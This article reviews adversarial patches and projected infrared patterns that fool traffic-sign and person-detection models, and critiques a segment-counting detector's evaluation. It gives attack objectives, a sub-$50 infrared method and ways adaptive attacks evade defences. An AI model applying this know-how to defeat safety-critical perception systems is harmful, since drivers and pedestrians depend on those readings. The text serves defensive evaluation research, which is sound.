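# Segmentation-based detection of localised adversarial perturbations: does it generalise beyond the attacks it was tuned on?

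## What is a localised adversarial perturbation, and what does it mean to detect one?

A localised adversarial perturbation is a change to one region of a scene or image that makes a computer-vision model give a wrong answer. The attacker can alter the pixels in that region without limit but leaves the rest unchanged. The perturbation can be a few stickers on a stop sign, a printed shirt or a pattern of light. Researchers call a printed or pasted perturbation an adversarial patch.

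Attackers usually target image classifiers and object detectors. An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture. An object detector searches a larger picture, puts a box around each object it finds, and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Cars use such models to read traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to detect people and vehicles.

Since the attacker leaves most of the image unchanged, one natural defence is to divide the image into regions and look for those that do not belong. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence of this kind, designed specifically for infrared patterns on traffic signs, and reports an F1-score (a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms) of up to 99%. This result does not show whether such a detector would catch a perturbation its designers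 had not planned for, and the answer depends a good deal on how we define an attack and detection.

### A faint change everywhere, or a strong change in one place

Early adversarial examples were mostly faint. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set out the traditional recipe before departing from it. The attacker starts with an image $x$, picks a target class $\hat{y}$, and searches for an altered image $\hat{x}$ that solves

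$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class, and the constraint limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person comparing the two images sees no difference.

This works well on image files but badly in the physical world. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that an attacker has to hack into the camera system to set individual pixel values. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) add that a camera may not register such slight changes, and that an attacker can't alter whatever is behind a road sign.

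Brown and colleagues gave up on subtlety and replaced part of the image outright. In general form, an attacker of this sort looks for the pattern

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; l \sim L,\; t \sim T} \big[ \mathcal{L}\big( f(A(p, x, l, t)),\, y \big) \big]$$

Here $p$ is a candidate pattern, $x$ is an image from a training collection $X$, $l$ is a location from a set of allowed positions $L$, and $t$ is a transformation from a set $T$, such as a rotation or a change of scale or brightness. The operator $A$ applies $t$ to the pattern and pastes the result into $x$ at $l$. The model $f$ makes a prediction on the resulting image, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as this prediction gets further from the correct answer $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over the images, positions and transformations, and $\arg\max$ selects the pattern with the largest average, $\hat{p}$,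 which the attacker prints.

In the version that Brown and colleagues used, the bracket holds $\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))$, so the pattern is optimised to make the classifier predict a chosen class rather than just any wrong one. Attacks on person detectors often instead minimise the object detector's confidence that a person is present. In both cases, an attacker with access to the model's internals can compute how each pixel of the pattern affects the result, adjust all the pixels to improve the attack, and repeat.

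The averaging lets a pattern keep working outdoors, where distance, angle and light change. Researchers sometimes deliberately leave it out when testing a defence. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) optimised a separate patch for each image and position, because a patch that only has to work in one scene is a harder test for the defence. They also put no limit on the pixel values inside the patch. Attackers who plan to print their patch tend to add penalties, one for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and another for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The second penalty also matters for detection, because some defences look for those changes.

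### Stickers, clothes, cars and light

Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes that resembled graffiti. They found the pattern by optimising over photographs of signs taken from many distances and angles, as well as over synthetic variations. Their classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The sticker that Brown and colleagues made later the same year did not need to touch the object being classified. When they placed it on a table next to a banana, a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

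Both attacks targeted classifiers, and it was not obvious that they would work on anything else. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard object detectors on the stop-sign images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They attributed this to the stop-sign team having cropped each picture to the sign before classifying it. An object detector has to find its own box and never places it exactly, so the pattern appears shifted and rescaled. Lu and colleagues saw no evidence at the time that any physical pattern could fool an object detector.

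That soon changed. Eykholt's team extended its method to YOLO, one of the two object detectors in question, and in 2019 engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium made a colourful printed square that, hung around the neck, hid its wearer from person-detection software. *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (Tangermann, 2019) introduced it to a general audience. Later attacks used clothing. A patch covers only a small part of the body, while a pattern over the whole garment also works from the side and from behind; *AdvTiles* (2026) is a recent example. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed a shirt and trousers that hid the wearer from an undefended object detector in 96% of test images. Such an outfit is only loosely "localised". It still occupies one region of the image, but that region is large and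 shaped like a person, so defences that expect a small square are poorly suited to it.

A perturbation made with light leaves nothing behind on the object. Zimmer and colleagues used an infrared flashlight to project patterns from a transparent film. Many cameras register infrared light that people cannot see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses a near-infrared display against traffic signs.

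In the most public recent case, in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a licence-plate camera from the company Flock at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. The YouTube channel Donut Media helped him. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen's system tests a pattern on detection software and keeps adjusting it while the software still recognises the object. He said the system had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns had beaten all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried.

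The wrap is a good illustration of the attack but rather weak evidence of its strength. Swearingen says the Flock camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car, though Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* pointed out that this was a single test. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* reported in September 2026 that, in a follow-up, the camera still detected the car when only the bodywork was wrapped, and failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well. Swearingen has published little about how the patterns work, as Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* also noted.

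The wrap and the Leuven patch are both hiding attacks, in which the object detector returns no box for an object in plain view. Other attacks let the model detect the object but change its label, either to any wrong class (untargeted) or to one particular class (targeted). Zimmer and colleagues argue that targeted attacks are worse on a road, because a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign is more dangerous than one that merely causes a disruption. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a third kind of attack, in which a patch resembles a normal object closely enough for the object detector to report one where there is none.

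### Raising an alarm, finding the pixels, repairing the prediction

Papers use the word "detection" for at least three tasks. The least demanding is deciding whether to raise an alarm about an image. DetectorGuard, a defence against hiding attacks, does only this, which is why Liu and colleagues describe it as an alerting algorithm.

Locating the perturbation takes more. The output is then a mask, a binary image with a 1 at every pixel that the detector judges to be part of the attack. Removal uses the mask to repair the prediction. Segment and Complete (SAC), the defence that Liu and colleagues built, computes

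$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \hat{M})$$

where $\hat{M}$ is the estimated mask and $\odot$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. The suspicious region turns black, and the object detector runs on what remains. A car that receives only an alarm about a stop sign still has no reading of the sign, so for many uses repair is the job that counts.

A defence that does one of these jobs well may still fail at the next. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on a common set of patches. NAPGuard, which trains a network to find patches, located them far more accurately than the rest, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. PAD did well on digital images but not on photographs of printed patches. It found and removed the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches, so the object detector still made errors.

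Segmentation-based detectors and closely related methods work in three ways. Some divide the image into segments (connected regions) and flag an attack if there are too many segments or if one has odd properties. Others use a neural network trained to label each pixel as patch or not. The rest cover or alter parts of the image and check whether the model's predictions stay consistent, on the reasoning that a patch can control the output only while it is visible.

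### What the attacker knows and what the detector has seen

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute the gradients of the patch objective. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. Eykholt and colleagues assumed white-box access, arguing in part that someone could reverse-engineer a close approximation of a car's model. Zimmer and colleagues assumed black-box access, with an attacker who sees only the classifier's output probabilities.

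White-box and black-box attacks overlap, because a pattern made using one model sometimes works on another. *PatchCleanser* (2021) classes the toaster sticker as a white-box attack, but Brown and colleagues also trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth they had held back, where it still worked far better than a pasted picture of a real toaster. Transfer is unreliable, though. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails to beat several different ones.

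White-box and black-box describe the attacker's access to the protected model, whereas seen and unseen describe how the detector was developed. An attack is unseen if neither its method nor its patterns were used to train the detector or to set its threshold, the score above which an input is classed as an attack. Even for a detector with no trained parts, an attack counts as seen if the designers used images altered by that attack to choose the threshold.

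Attackers also differ in whether they take the detector into account. A non-adaptive attacker targets only the protected model, while an adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and tries to evade it while still fooling the model, typically by adding the detector's output to the attack's objective. An attack can have white-box access to the protected model without being adaptive. Zheng and colleagues, for example, generated 94 types of patches with full access to the object detectors they attacked, but most of their tests ran those patches against defences that had played no part in the optimisation.

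A patch detector can do well on familiar patches by relying on a feature they share, which the patches in a new attack may lack. Liu and colleagues trained SAC on patches they generated themselves. Zheng and colleagues then tested it using average precision for people, which summarises how well the object detector still finds them. Under AdvPatch, the method behind the Leuven square, SAC raised average precision from about 34% to 52%. Under GNAP, which uses a generative model to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, average precision was 73.48% without SAC and 73.47% with it. GNAP is a much weaker attack, so there was less damage to repair, but SAC repaired none of it. Zheng and colleagues attribute this failure to the difference in distribution between naturalistic patches and noisier ones.

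An adaptive attacker looks for weaknesses in the defence. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on Feature Norm Clipping, a defence that caps unusually large values inside the network and does no segmenting. They enlarged the patch in steps, up to one and a half times the standard edge length. Average precision stayed above 60% at every size when the patches ignored the defence, but fell quickly when they took it into account. At the largest size, the defended object detector did no better against these patches than an undefended one.

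Adaptive attacks differ, so a detector can withstand one and fail against another. Liu and colleagues attacked the whole SAC pipeline themselves and reported that it held up, but Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed it with their own adaptive attack.

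## How does counting image segments catch projected infrared patterns?

The infrared detector that Zimmer and colleagues built is much simpler than SAC. It runs a general-purpose segmentation model on a picture of a traffic sign, counts the segments, and raises an alarm if there are too many. They used attack images only to set the threshold, not to train the model, so the detector might generalise better than one trained to recognise patches. Whether we can expect that depends on why this attack breaks a sign into so many segments.

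### Light that only the camera registers

People can see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nanometres. Silicon camera sensors respond up to about 1,100 nanometres, according to *Color Restoration of RGBN Multispectral Filter Array Sensor Images*, so they also register near-infrared light, the range just beyond red. Each pixel of a colour camera sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only the total amount of light that passes through. If near-infrared light also passes through, the pixel cannot separate it from visible light. Most dyes and pigments are partly transparent to near-infrared light, so the amount a surface reflects depends on its material as well as its visible colour.

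A driver looking at a sign under an infrared lamp notices nothing, but the sign's colours shift in the camera image. Zimmer and colleagues measured the largest shift in the red channel. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* notes that the light can look purple or magenta on other sensors.

Consumer cameras usually have a filter in front of the sensor that blocks infrared, as *An Acquisition Method for Visible and Near Infrared Images* describes. Many car cameras leave it out because it adds cost and makes the camera worse in low light. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), an earlier attack that used infrared lasers, also relied on the filter being absent. The attack doesn't work on cameras that have the filter. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* compared the same sensor with and without one, and two classifiers got every attacked image wrong without the filter and every one right with it.

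Zimmer and colleagues accept that a filter would hide their patterns completely, but they consider it impractical because it would hamper night vision and the detection of lane markings, and a large fleet would need many filters. They also tried covering signs with infrared-absorbing film, but this made the signs harder to recognise in ordinary light. A software detector matters only for cameras without a filter.

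### How the attack builds its pattern

The attacker's infrared lamp and printed film together cost less than $50. Black squares on the film block the light. The projected pattern is therefore a kind of negative: the squares on the sign keep their normal colour, and the colour of everything around them shifts. Zimmer and colleagues simulate this with

$$\mathrm{IR}_c = \mathrm{VIS}_c + \rho_c \, \mathrm{VIS}_r, \qquad x' = x \odot P + \mathrm{IR}(x) \odot (1 - P)$$

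Here $\mathrm{VIS}_c$ is a pixel's value in colour channel $c$ under ordinary light, $\mathrm{VIS}_r$ is its value in the red channel, and $\rho_c$ is a factor the team measured on real signs. The factor shrinks as the surroundings get brighter because the lamp's power is fixed. $P$ is 1 where the film blocks the lamp and 0 elsewhere, so $x'$ combines the original image $x$ with its infrared-lit version.

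The attacker then has to decide where the squares go. The search starts from random positions, moves some of the squares to new random positions, and keeps the change only if it brings the classifier closer to the wrong answer. For a targeted attack, the quantity to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x')$$

where $f_i$ is the classifier's probability for class $i$ and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. Once $\mathcal{L}$ is negative, the target class has the highest probability and the search stops. Early steps move half of the squares, and later steps move fewer, down to one at a time. For the physical tests, the team also averaged over changes in angle, distance, brightness, alignment and blur, as the makers of printed patches do.

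This objective does not favour neat shapes. In the physical tests, the squares sat on a 16 by 16 grid over the picture of the sign, and in most of the simulations the attack could fill up to 192 of the 256 positions. A random search scatters squares across the whole sign, and each border between shifted and unshifted colour is an edge that a segmentation model can find.

### How well the attack works

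In simulations with very dim surroundings (10 lux), the attack made the classifier misread German speed-limit signs as the lowest limit in 96.1% of cases and as the highest in 99.9%. It made a stop sign read as a chosen speed limit less often, in 76.4% of cases. Success rates on American signs were 98% or more. Bright surroundings are the attack's main weakness. At 5,000 lux, the three rates on the German signs fell to 4.7%, 10.4% and 1.3% respectively, and direct sunlight is much brighter than that.

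The physical tests took place at around 1,000 lux, with ten patterns for each type of attack. Indoors, every pattern worked. Outdoors, nine of the ten patterns meant to make the classifier report a lower speed limit succeeded, as did eight of the ten meant to make it report a higher one. The stop-sign, untargeted and hiding attacks succeeded every time. When the team drove past the sign at 10 and 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of the video frames.

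The choice of classifiers may inflate some of these numbers. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found that the small networks common in this research, which Zimmer and colleagues also used, are significantly easier to attack than general-purpose ones. But the infrared attack also works on larger networks. In simulation at 10 lux, it fooled three of them more than 95% of the time when the search for a pattern used the network being attacked, and patterns made for one network fooled another 56% to 77% of the time.

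### Which existing defences did they try?

Zimmer and colleagues tested three existing defences against simulated patterns on German signs, again at 10 lux, where the attack is strongest. Without a defence, 95.2% of the untargeted attacks succeeded.

Two of the defences smooth the image before the classifier receives it. Local smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, reduced the attack's success rate to 61.8%. Non-local smoothing, which draws on a larger region, reduced it to 67.7%. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the classifier's training data, reduced it to 62.9%. None of the three lowered accuracy on clean signs by much, but most attacks still succeeded against each of them.

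They dismissed several others by argument, without running them:

- PatchCleanser covers parts of the image and compares the predictions. On a speed-limit sign the cover may hide the digits, and the method assumes a patch smaller than the cover, whereas the infrared pattern spans the whole sign.
- One detector looks for the speckle that laser light leaves on a surface. A flashlight leaves no strong speckle.
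- Some defences look for predictions that change from one video frame to the next. In one drive-past the attack produced the same wrong label in all but one of 163 frames, so there was almost nothing to notice.
- Others rely on how objects look, move and interact, which works for cars and pedestrians but offers little for a sign on a pole.

These arguments are mostly convincing, though the one about video frames is weaker than the rest. Other drives had success rates nearer 80%, so the label must have been less stable in them. Zimmer and colleagues also couldn't get the source code for some of the methods they would have needed to check.

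### From image to alarm

Their own detector is based on the observation that a perturbed sign contains far more shapes and edges than an ordinary one. They count the shapes with Segment Anything (SAM), a model Meta released in 2023 that finds regions in almost any picture. In its automatic mode, SAM lays a grid of points over the image and proposes regions around each point at several scales. It then drops low-scoring proposals and near-duplicates. One region can sit inside another, so SAM may return a stop sign as one segment and each of its four letters as another.

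If $\mathcal{F}(x)$ is the set of segments SAM returns for an image $x$, the rule is

$$\text{raise an alarm if } \lvert \mathcal{F}(x) \rvert > \nu$$

where the bars denote the number of segments and $\nu$ is the threshold. That is the entire method. Zimmer and colleagues describe no filtering: they do not discard tiny segments, look at colours, or check whether a segment lies on the sign or behind it. Every region that SAM returns counts as one shape. The output is an alarm for the image as a whole, with no mask and no corrected reading of the sign.

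They chose SAM to make the count robust to changes in brightness, but the count still depends on how SAM is run. The description gives the version of SAM (ViT-L, the middle one of three sizes) but not the density of the point grid or the cut-offs for dropping proposals. It also doesn't make clear whether SAM receives the whole camera frame or a picture cropped to the sign. *Simplicity in Complexity* (2024), which studies why some pictures look more complicated than others, used a grid of 64 points per side because this let SAM find finer segments. With a different grid, the same sign could have a different count, so a threshold of 22 could be stricter or looser.

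That study used the number of SAM segments to estimate an image's visual complexity, and found that the count agreed well with people's ratings. So an alarm from the infrared detector means that the picture of the sign is unusually complex. Inferring an attack from the alarm requires assuming that clean signs are simple.

### Data and results

The test images of signs came from the team's own physical experiments. Some were taken with a static camera and the others from a moving vehicle, and each group has its own threshold.

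| | Static camera | Moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 54 | 476 |
| Perturbed images | 400 | 1,158 |
| Threshold $\nu$ | 22 | 9 |
| Clean images that raise no alarm | 100% | 96.63% |
| Perturbed images that raise no alarm | 2.05% | 25.3% |
| F1-score | 99% | 85% |

The 99% in the paper's abstract therefore comes from the static camera. The detector missed a quarter of the perturbed images taken from the moving car.

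Zimmer and colleagues call the share of missed images "ASR", for attack success rate. The slides for their 2026 conference talk make this clear by pairing an ASR of about 2% with a detection rate of 98%, and an ASR of about 25% with a detection rate of 75%. In the slides, they also give the number of static images as about 1,000 instead of 454, and they don't explain the difference.

This label makes one of their comparisons misleading. They compare the 25.3% with the 62% to 68% for smoothing and adversarial training, and conclude that their detector outperforms the other defences by a substantial margin. But the other defences were tested on simulated patterns at 10 lux, and the detector was tested on real photographs. The percentages also measure different things, because an attack on smoothing succeeds when the classifier still gives a wrong answer, while an attack on the detector succeeds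 when the detector raises no alarm.

There were no false alarms among the 54 clean static images, but that is a small sample. If the true rate were 5% and the images were independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms would still be about one in sixteen. About 16 of the 476 clean images taken from the moving car caused false alarms. At that rate, a camera that analyses 30 frames a second would produce about one false alarm for every second it had a clean sign in view, unless the system combined frames before reacting.

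### Why 22 segments became 9

Zimmer and colleagues attribute the weaker result to distance, because objects that appear small in the image are harder to segment. The drives started 30 metres from the sign, while the camera in the static tests stood 4 to 9 metres away along the road.

A sign at 30 metres covers about 1/56 of the pixels it covers at 4 metres. When the team optimised its patterns for distance, it included signs only 18 pixels across, the smallest the classifier could still read. At that size, each square of a pattern on a 16 by 16 grid is about one pixel wide. The classifier can still respond to the overall change in colour, but no segmentation model can separate the squares. Motion blur also makes the squares harder to separate, because it smears the borders between them, and so does a low-resolution camera. The attack can therefore still work at distances where the image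 no longer contains the evidence the detector relies on.

Having two thresholds is awkward in practice, because the same car sometimes stands still near a sign and sometimes approaches one from far away, and Zimmer and colleagues give no rule for switching between them. They also don't report what happens if one threshold is used for both. Keeping it at 22 would presumably miss many more of the perturbed images from the moving car. Lowering it to 9 everywhere would probably cause false alarms close up, because some clean static images must have had counts not far below 22. Otherwise a lower threshold would have caught the last 2% of the perturbed images without adding false alarms. A threshold that rises with the size of the sign in the image might solve this, but someone would have to fit it and test it.

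### What the threshold had already seen

Zimmer and colleagues set $\nu$ using the clean and perturbed images from their static and moving tests, then reported the detector's performance on those same images. They describe no separate test set, so the results do not show whether the detector generalises to attacks it was not tuned on.

This may not inflate the score much, if the aim is to predict performance on more images of the same kind. The designers fitted only one number in each setting, the threshold, which is too few to overfit hundreds of images. New photographs of the same patterns, taken with the same camera and on the same sorts of sign, would probably give a similar result. Chance could have had more effect on the static threshold, because there were few clean static images and one or two unusually cluttered signs could have moved it.

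The bigger limitation is that all the perturbed images came from one attack. Zimmer and colleagues did not try the detector on stickers, printed patches, laser spots or visible projections, nor did they separately test infrared patterns with larger or fewer shapes. They also neither tested nor discussed an adaptive attacker, who would look for a pattern with a low segment count, even though the attack often succeeded with far fewer squares in their own simulations. However, they present the detector as a remedy for their own attack and do not claim that it works against others.

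### Where the count should work and where it should fail

Suppose SAM finds $n$ segments in a picture of a clean sign and an attack adds $d$ more. The detector catches the attack only if $n + d$ exceeds the threshold $\nu$, and passes the clean sign only if $n \le \nu$. If a clean stop sign had ten segments, counting its letters, border, pole and background, an attacker could add twelve without exceeding the static threshold of 22. The rule is reliable only if clean signs have low counts and every attack adds many segments. Zimmer and colleagues tested none of the cases below, so the expected outcomes are inferences from this rule.

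A large, plain sticker adds one segment, or perhaps two if it has a border, and may even lower the count if it covers some of the letters. The detector should therefore miss it, even if it badly fools the classifier. The detector should also miss the handful of black and white stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on their stop sign, at least at a threshold of 22. A printed patch with a busy pattern is harder to predict, because SAM might return it as one object or split it into dozens of pieces.

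An infrared attack can succeed without adding many edges to the image. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* uses a spinning blade of infrared lights that the camera records as a single bright disc or as two wedges. With a 30-centimetre disc in front of a stop sign, one common classifier got every frame wrong at distances from 5 to 20 metres. A disc adds very few segments, so the count should barely change. Zimmer and colleagues checked that their own lamp did not change the classifier's answer without a pattern, but that does not hold for every infrared light source, so counting segments may miss new infrared attacks.

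The team behind that display built a different detector, which looks for overexposed regions surrounded by more very bright red and blue pixels than very bright green ones, a trace that infrared light leaves on their sensor. It caught between 55% and 99% of the attacked images, depending on the test, with two false alarms in about 27,000 clean ones. Neither team tested its detector on the other's attack. Each detector looks for a side effect of one way of making an infrared pattern. The segment-counting detector looks for many small shapes, and the other looks for an overexposed area with a magenta fringe.

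On a dirty sign, the likely error is a false alarm. Splashes of mud, peeling paint, rust spots or patches of snow can each become a segment, so a badly weathered sign could easily exceed the threshold. An even layer of dust, by contrast, changes the sign's colour but adds few shapes. Clean signs with a lot of text, such as parking signs that list hours and exceptions, can also cause false alarms because each letter may count as a segment.

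The shadow of a leafy branch is probably the harmless case that is hardest to distinguish from an attack. Sunlight through leaves breaks the surface of a sign into many small light and dark areas, much as the infrared projector does. SAM, which Zimmer and colleagues chose for its robustness to brightness, may ignore soft shadows, but sharp shadows create real edges in the image. Telling these shadows from a projected pattern would take something other than a segment count, such as the colour of the lit areas.

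If SAM receives the whole frame of a busy street, windows, cars, trees and other signs will push the segment count far above 22 even without an attack. The rule makes sense only for an image cropped closely to the sign, and even then a cluttered background adds segments at the edges. Cropping also requires an object detector to find the sign first. If an attack hides the sign from the detector, there is no crop to segment and the count never happens. The segment counter would need a separate way of finding signs, one that the infrared pattern does not also disable.

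## What do F1-scores and the other reported metrics measure?

F1 depends heavily on the share of test images that show an attack. The infrared detector scored 99% on static photographs, but a rule that raised an alarm for every image would have scored 94% on the same set. The other metrics in this field also depend on choices that the headline number doesn't show.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

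A detector that raises alarms has four possible outcomes for each image. It can catch an attack (a true positive, TP), miss one (a false negative, FN), raise a false alarm on a clean image (a false positive, FP) or correctly let a clean image pass (a true negative, TN). Three rates follow from these counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

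Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that cause an alarm. Precision can be high even when recall is very low. In *Detect and Suppress* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, a patch detector flagged fewer than 6% of frames with a plain white patch, a kind missing from its training data. Its precision was still about 80% because it hardly ever flagged clean frames.

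The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so it is only about 0.11 on the white patches. The formula leaves out true negatives, so a detector with ten false alarms gets the same F1-score whether it correctly passed fifty clean images or fifty million.

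All of these numbers change with the threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms and more misses. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The equal-error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacked images missed equals the share of clean images falsely flagged.

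Zimmer and colleagues report an EER of about 2% for the static images and mark both of their thresholds as the best by this criterion. That claim about the thresholds is hard to reconcile with their results for the moving car, where the two error rates at the threshold of 9 are 3.4% and 25.3%. Segment counts are whole numbers, so the rates change in jumps, which may explain some of the difference between them.

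### Recomputing the infrared detector's scores

An F1-score also depends on which class counts as positive, and Zimmer and colleagues do not say which they used. The counts below, derived from their numbers of images and published rates, give the reported scores only if "perturbed" is the positive class.

| | Static camera | Moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images caught | 392 | 865 |
| Perturbed images missed | 8 | 293 |
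| False alarms | 0 | 16 |
| Clean images passed | 54 | 460 |
| F1, "perturbed" as positive | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| F1, "clean" as positive | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| F1 of an alarm for every image | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The scores in the last row follow from the mix of perturbed and clean images in each test set. A detector that raises an alarm for every image catches all 400 perturbed static images and raises 54 false alarms, so its F1-score is 800/854, or 0.94. For the moving car, the same calculation gives 2316/2792, or 0.83. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier that can't tell the classes apart at all gets its best expected F1-score by labelling everything positive, and that this score is close to 1 when positives are common.

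The moving-car score of 0.85 is only 0.02 higher than a rule that flags every image would score. But the detector flagged only 3.4% of the clean images, so it would raise far fewer false alarms than the rule. This advantage barely shows in the published score because perturbed images outnumber clean ones by more than two to one. With equal numbers of each and the same error rates, the detector would score about 0.84 and the rule 0.67.

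The static score is more clearly above its baseline, but false alarms barely change it. With only 54 clean images, a true false-alarm rate of about 5% remains possible at 95% confidence. That rate would mean roughly three false alarms, which would lower the F1-score only from 0.990 to 0.986. A detector could therefore score 99% on this test set whether it never raises a false alarm or raises one for every twentieth clean sign.

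### What happens when attacks are rare

Nearly nine in ten of the static test images show an attack, but most cameras will see very few attacks, if any. Write $\pi$ for the share of images that show an attack, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-alarm rate. Precision is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to show that precision falls sharply as $\pi$ shrinks, unless the false-alarm rate shrinks with it.

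Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows an attack, and that a detector has 98% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million images, the detector catches 98 of the 100 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is just under 1% and its F1-score is about 0.02. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the same detector would have an F1-score of 0.98.

The figure of one attack in 10,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but the conclusion holds for any small share of attacks. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so the 9,999 false alarms might come from a few hundred signs, and a system that combined frames could remove some of these false alarms.

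Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the base-rate problem in security research to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on network intrusion detection. Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions reaching one in a thousand. The detector of malicious computer commands in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) also produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they only later worked out that the base rate was the cause.

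In the example above, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about one in 10,000. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent clean images with no false alarms. The infrared detector had only 530 clean images. The overexposure detector in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* comes much closer, with two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images. At that rate, the million images would produce about 74 false alarms instead of 9,999.

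A detector with a high AUC can still raise more false alarms than true ones when attacks are rare, because AUC summarises all thresholds, including many with far more false alarms than anyone would accept. In a neighbouring field, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879 that raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the cases were attacks. The detector also flagged 39% of the difficult harmless cases, compared with 12% of the ordinary ones. For traffic signs, a difficult harmless case would be a muddy sign or one under a leafy branch, and a false-alarm rate measured on clean, well-lit signs doesn't cover these.

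*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends computing the AUC only up to a false-alarm rate that people could handle in practice. It also recommends precision and recall for detecting rare attacks, but warns that both can mislead if the test data contain too many attacks, as the infrared test sets do.

### The same score over images, objects or pixels

F1 can be calculated over different units. Zimmer and colleagues count images, while other researchers count pixels or patches, treating each patch as an object to find.

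If a photograph contains one large patch of 9,100 pixels and nine small ones of 100 pixels each, and a detector perfectly marks only the large one, its score depends on whether we count images, pixels or objects. At the image level, it made no mistake, because it raised an alarm for an attacked image. At the pixel level, it found 91% of the patch area with no false positives, for an F1-score of 0.95. At the object level, it found one patch in ten, for an F1-score of 0.18. If each small patch hides a different pedestrian, the object score is the one that matters. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* describes a similar medical case, in which an algorithm finds nearly all of the diseased volume in a scan but misses entire lesions.

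A serious failure can also barely change the pixel scores. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a network to mark patch pixels and tested it on aerial and satellite pictures. Its pixel-level F1-score was 99.5% against patches designed to fool only the image classifier and 99.0% against patches designed to fool the marking network as well. The classifier's accuracy on the repaired pictures was 85.0% with the first kind of patch and 76.4% with the second.

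The share of patch pixels that the network missed rose from 0.2% to 1.2%, or from about 12 pixels to about 71 for patches of this size. If the network had missed 1.2% of the patches completely and marked the rest perfectly, accuracy would have fallen by only about one point. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore probably comes from pictures in which a sliver of the patch stayed visible. Xu and colleagues also observed that leftover pixels, especially along the border, can affect the result.

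### How well a mask fits the patch

Papers that report masks usually measure them with intersection over union (IoU), the area that the mask and the patch share, divided by the area that they cover together. In pixel counts,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

IoU is related to the pixel-level F1-score by $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$ when both use the same counts. IoU gives lower scores for partial overlap. For example, an F1-score of 0.90 corresponds to an IoU of 0.82.

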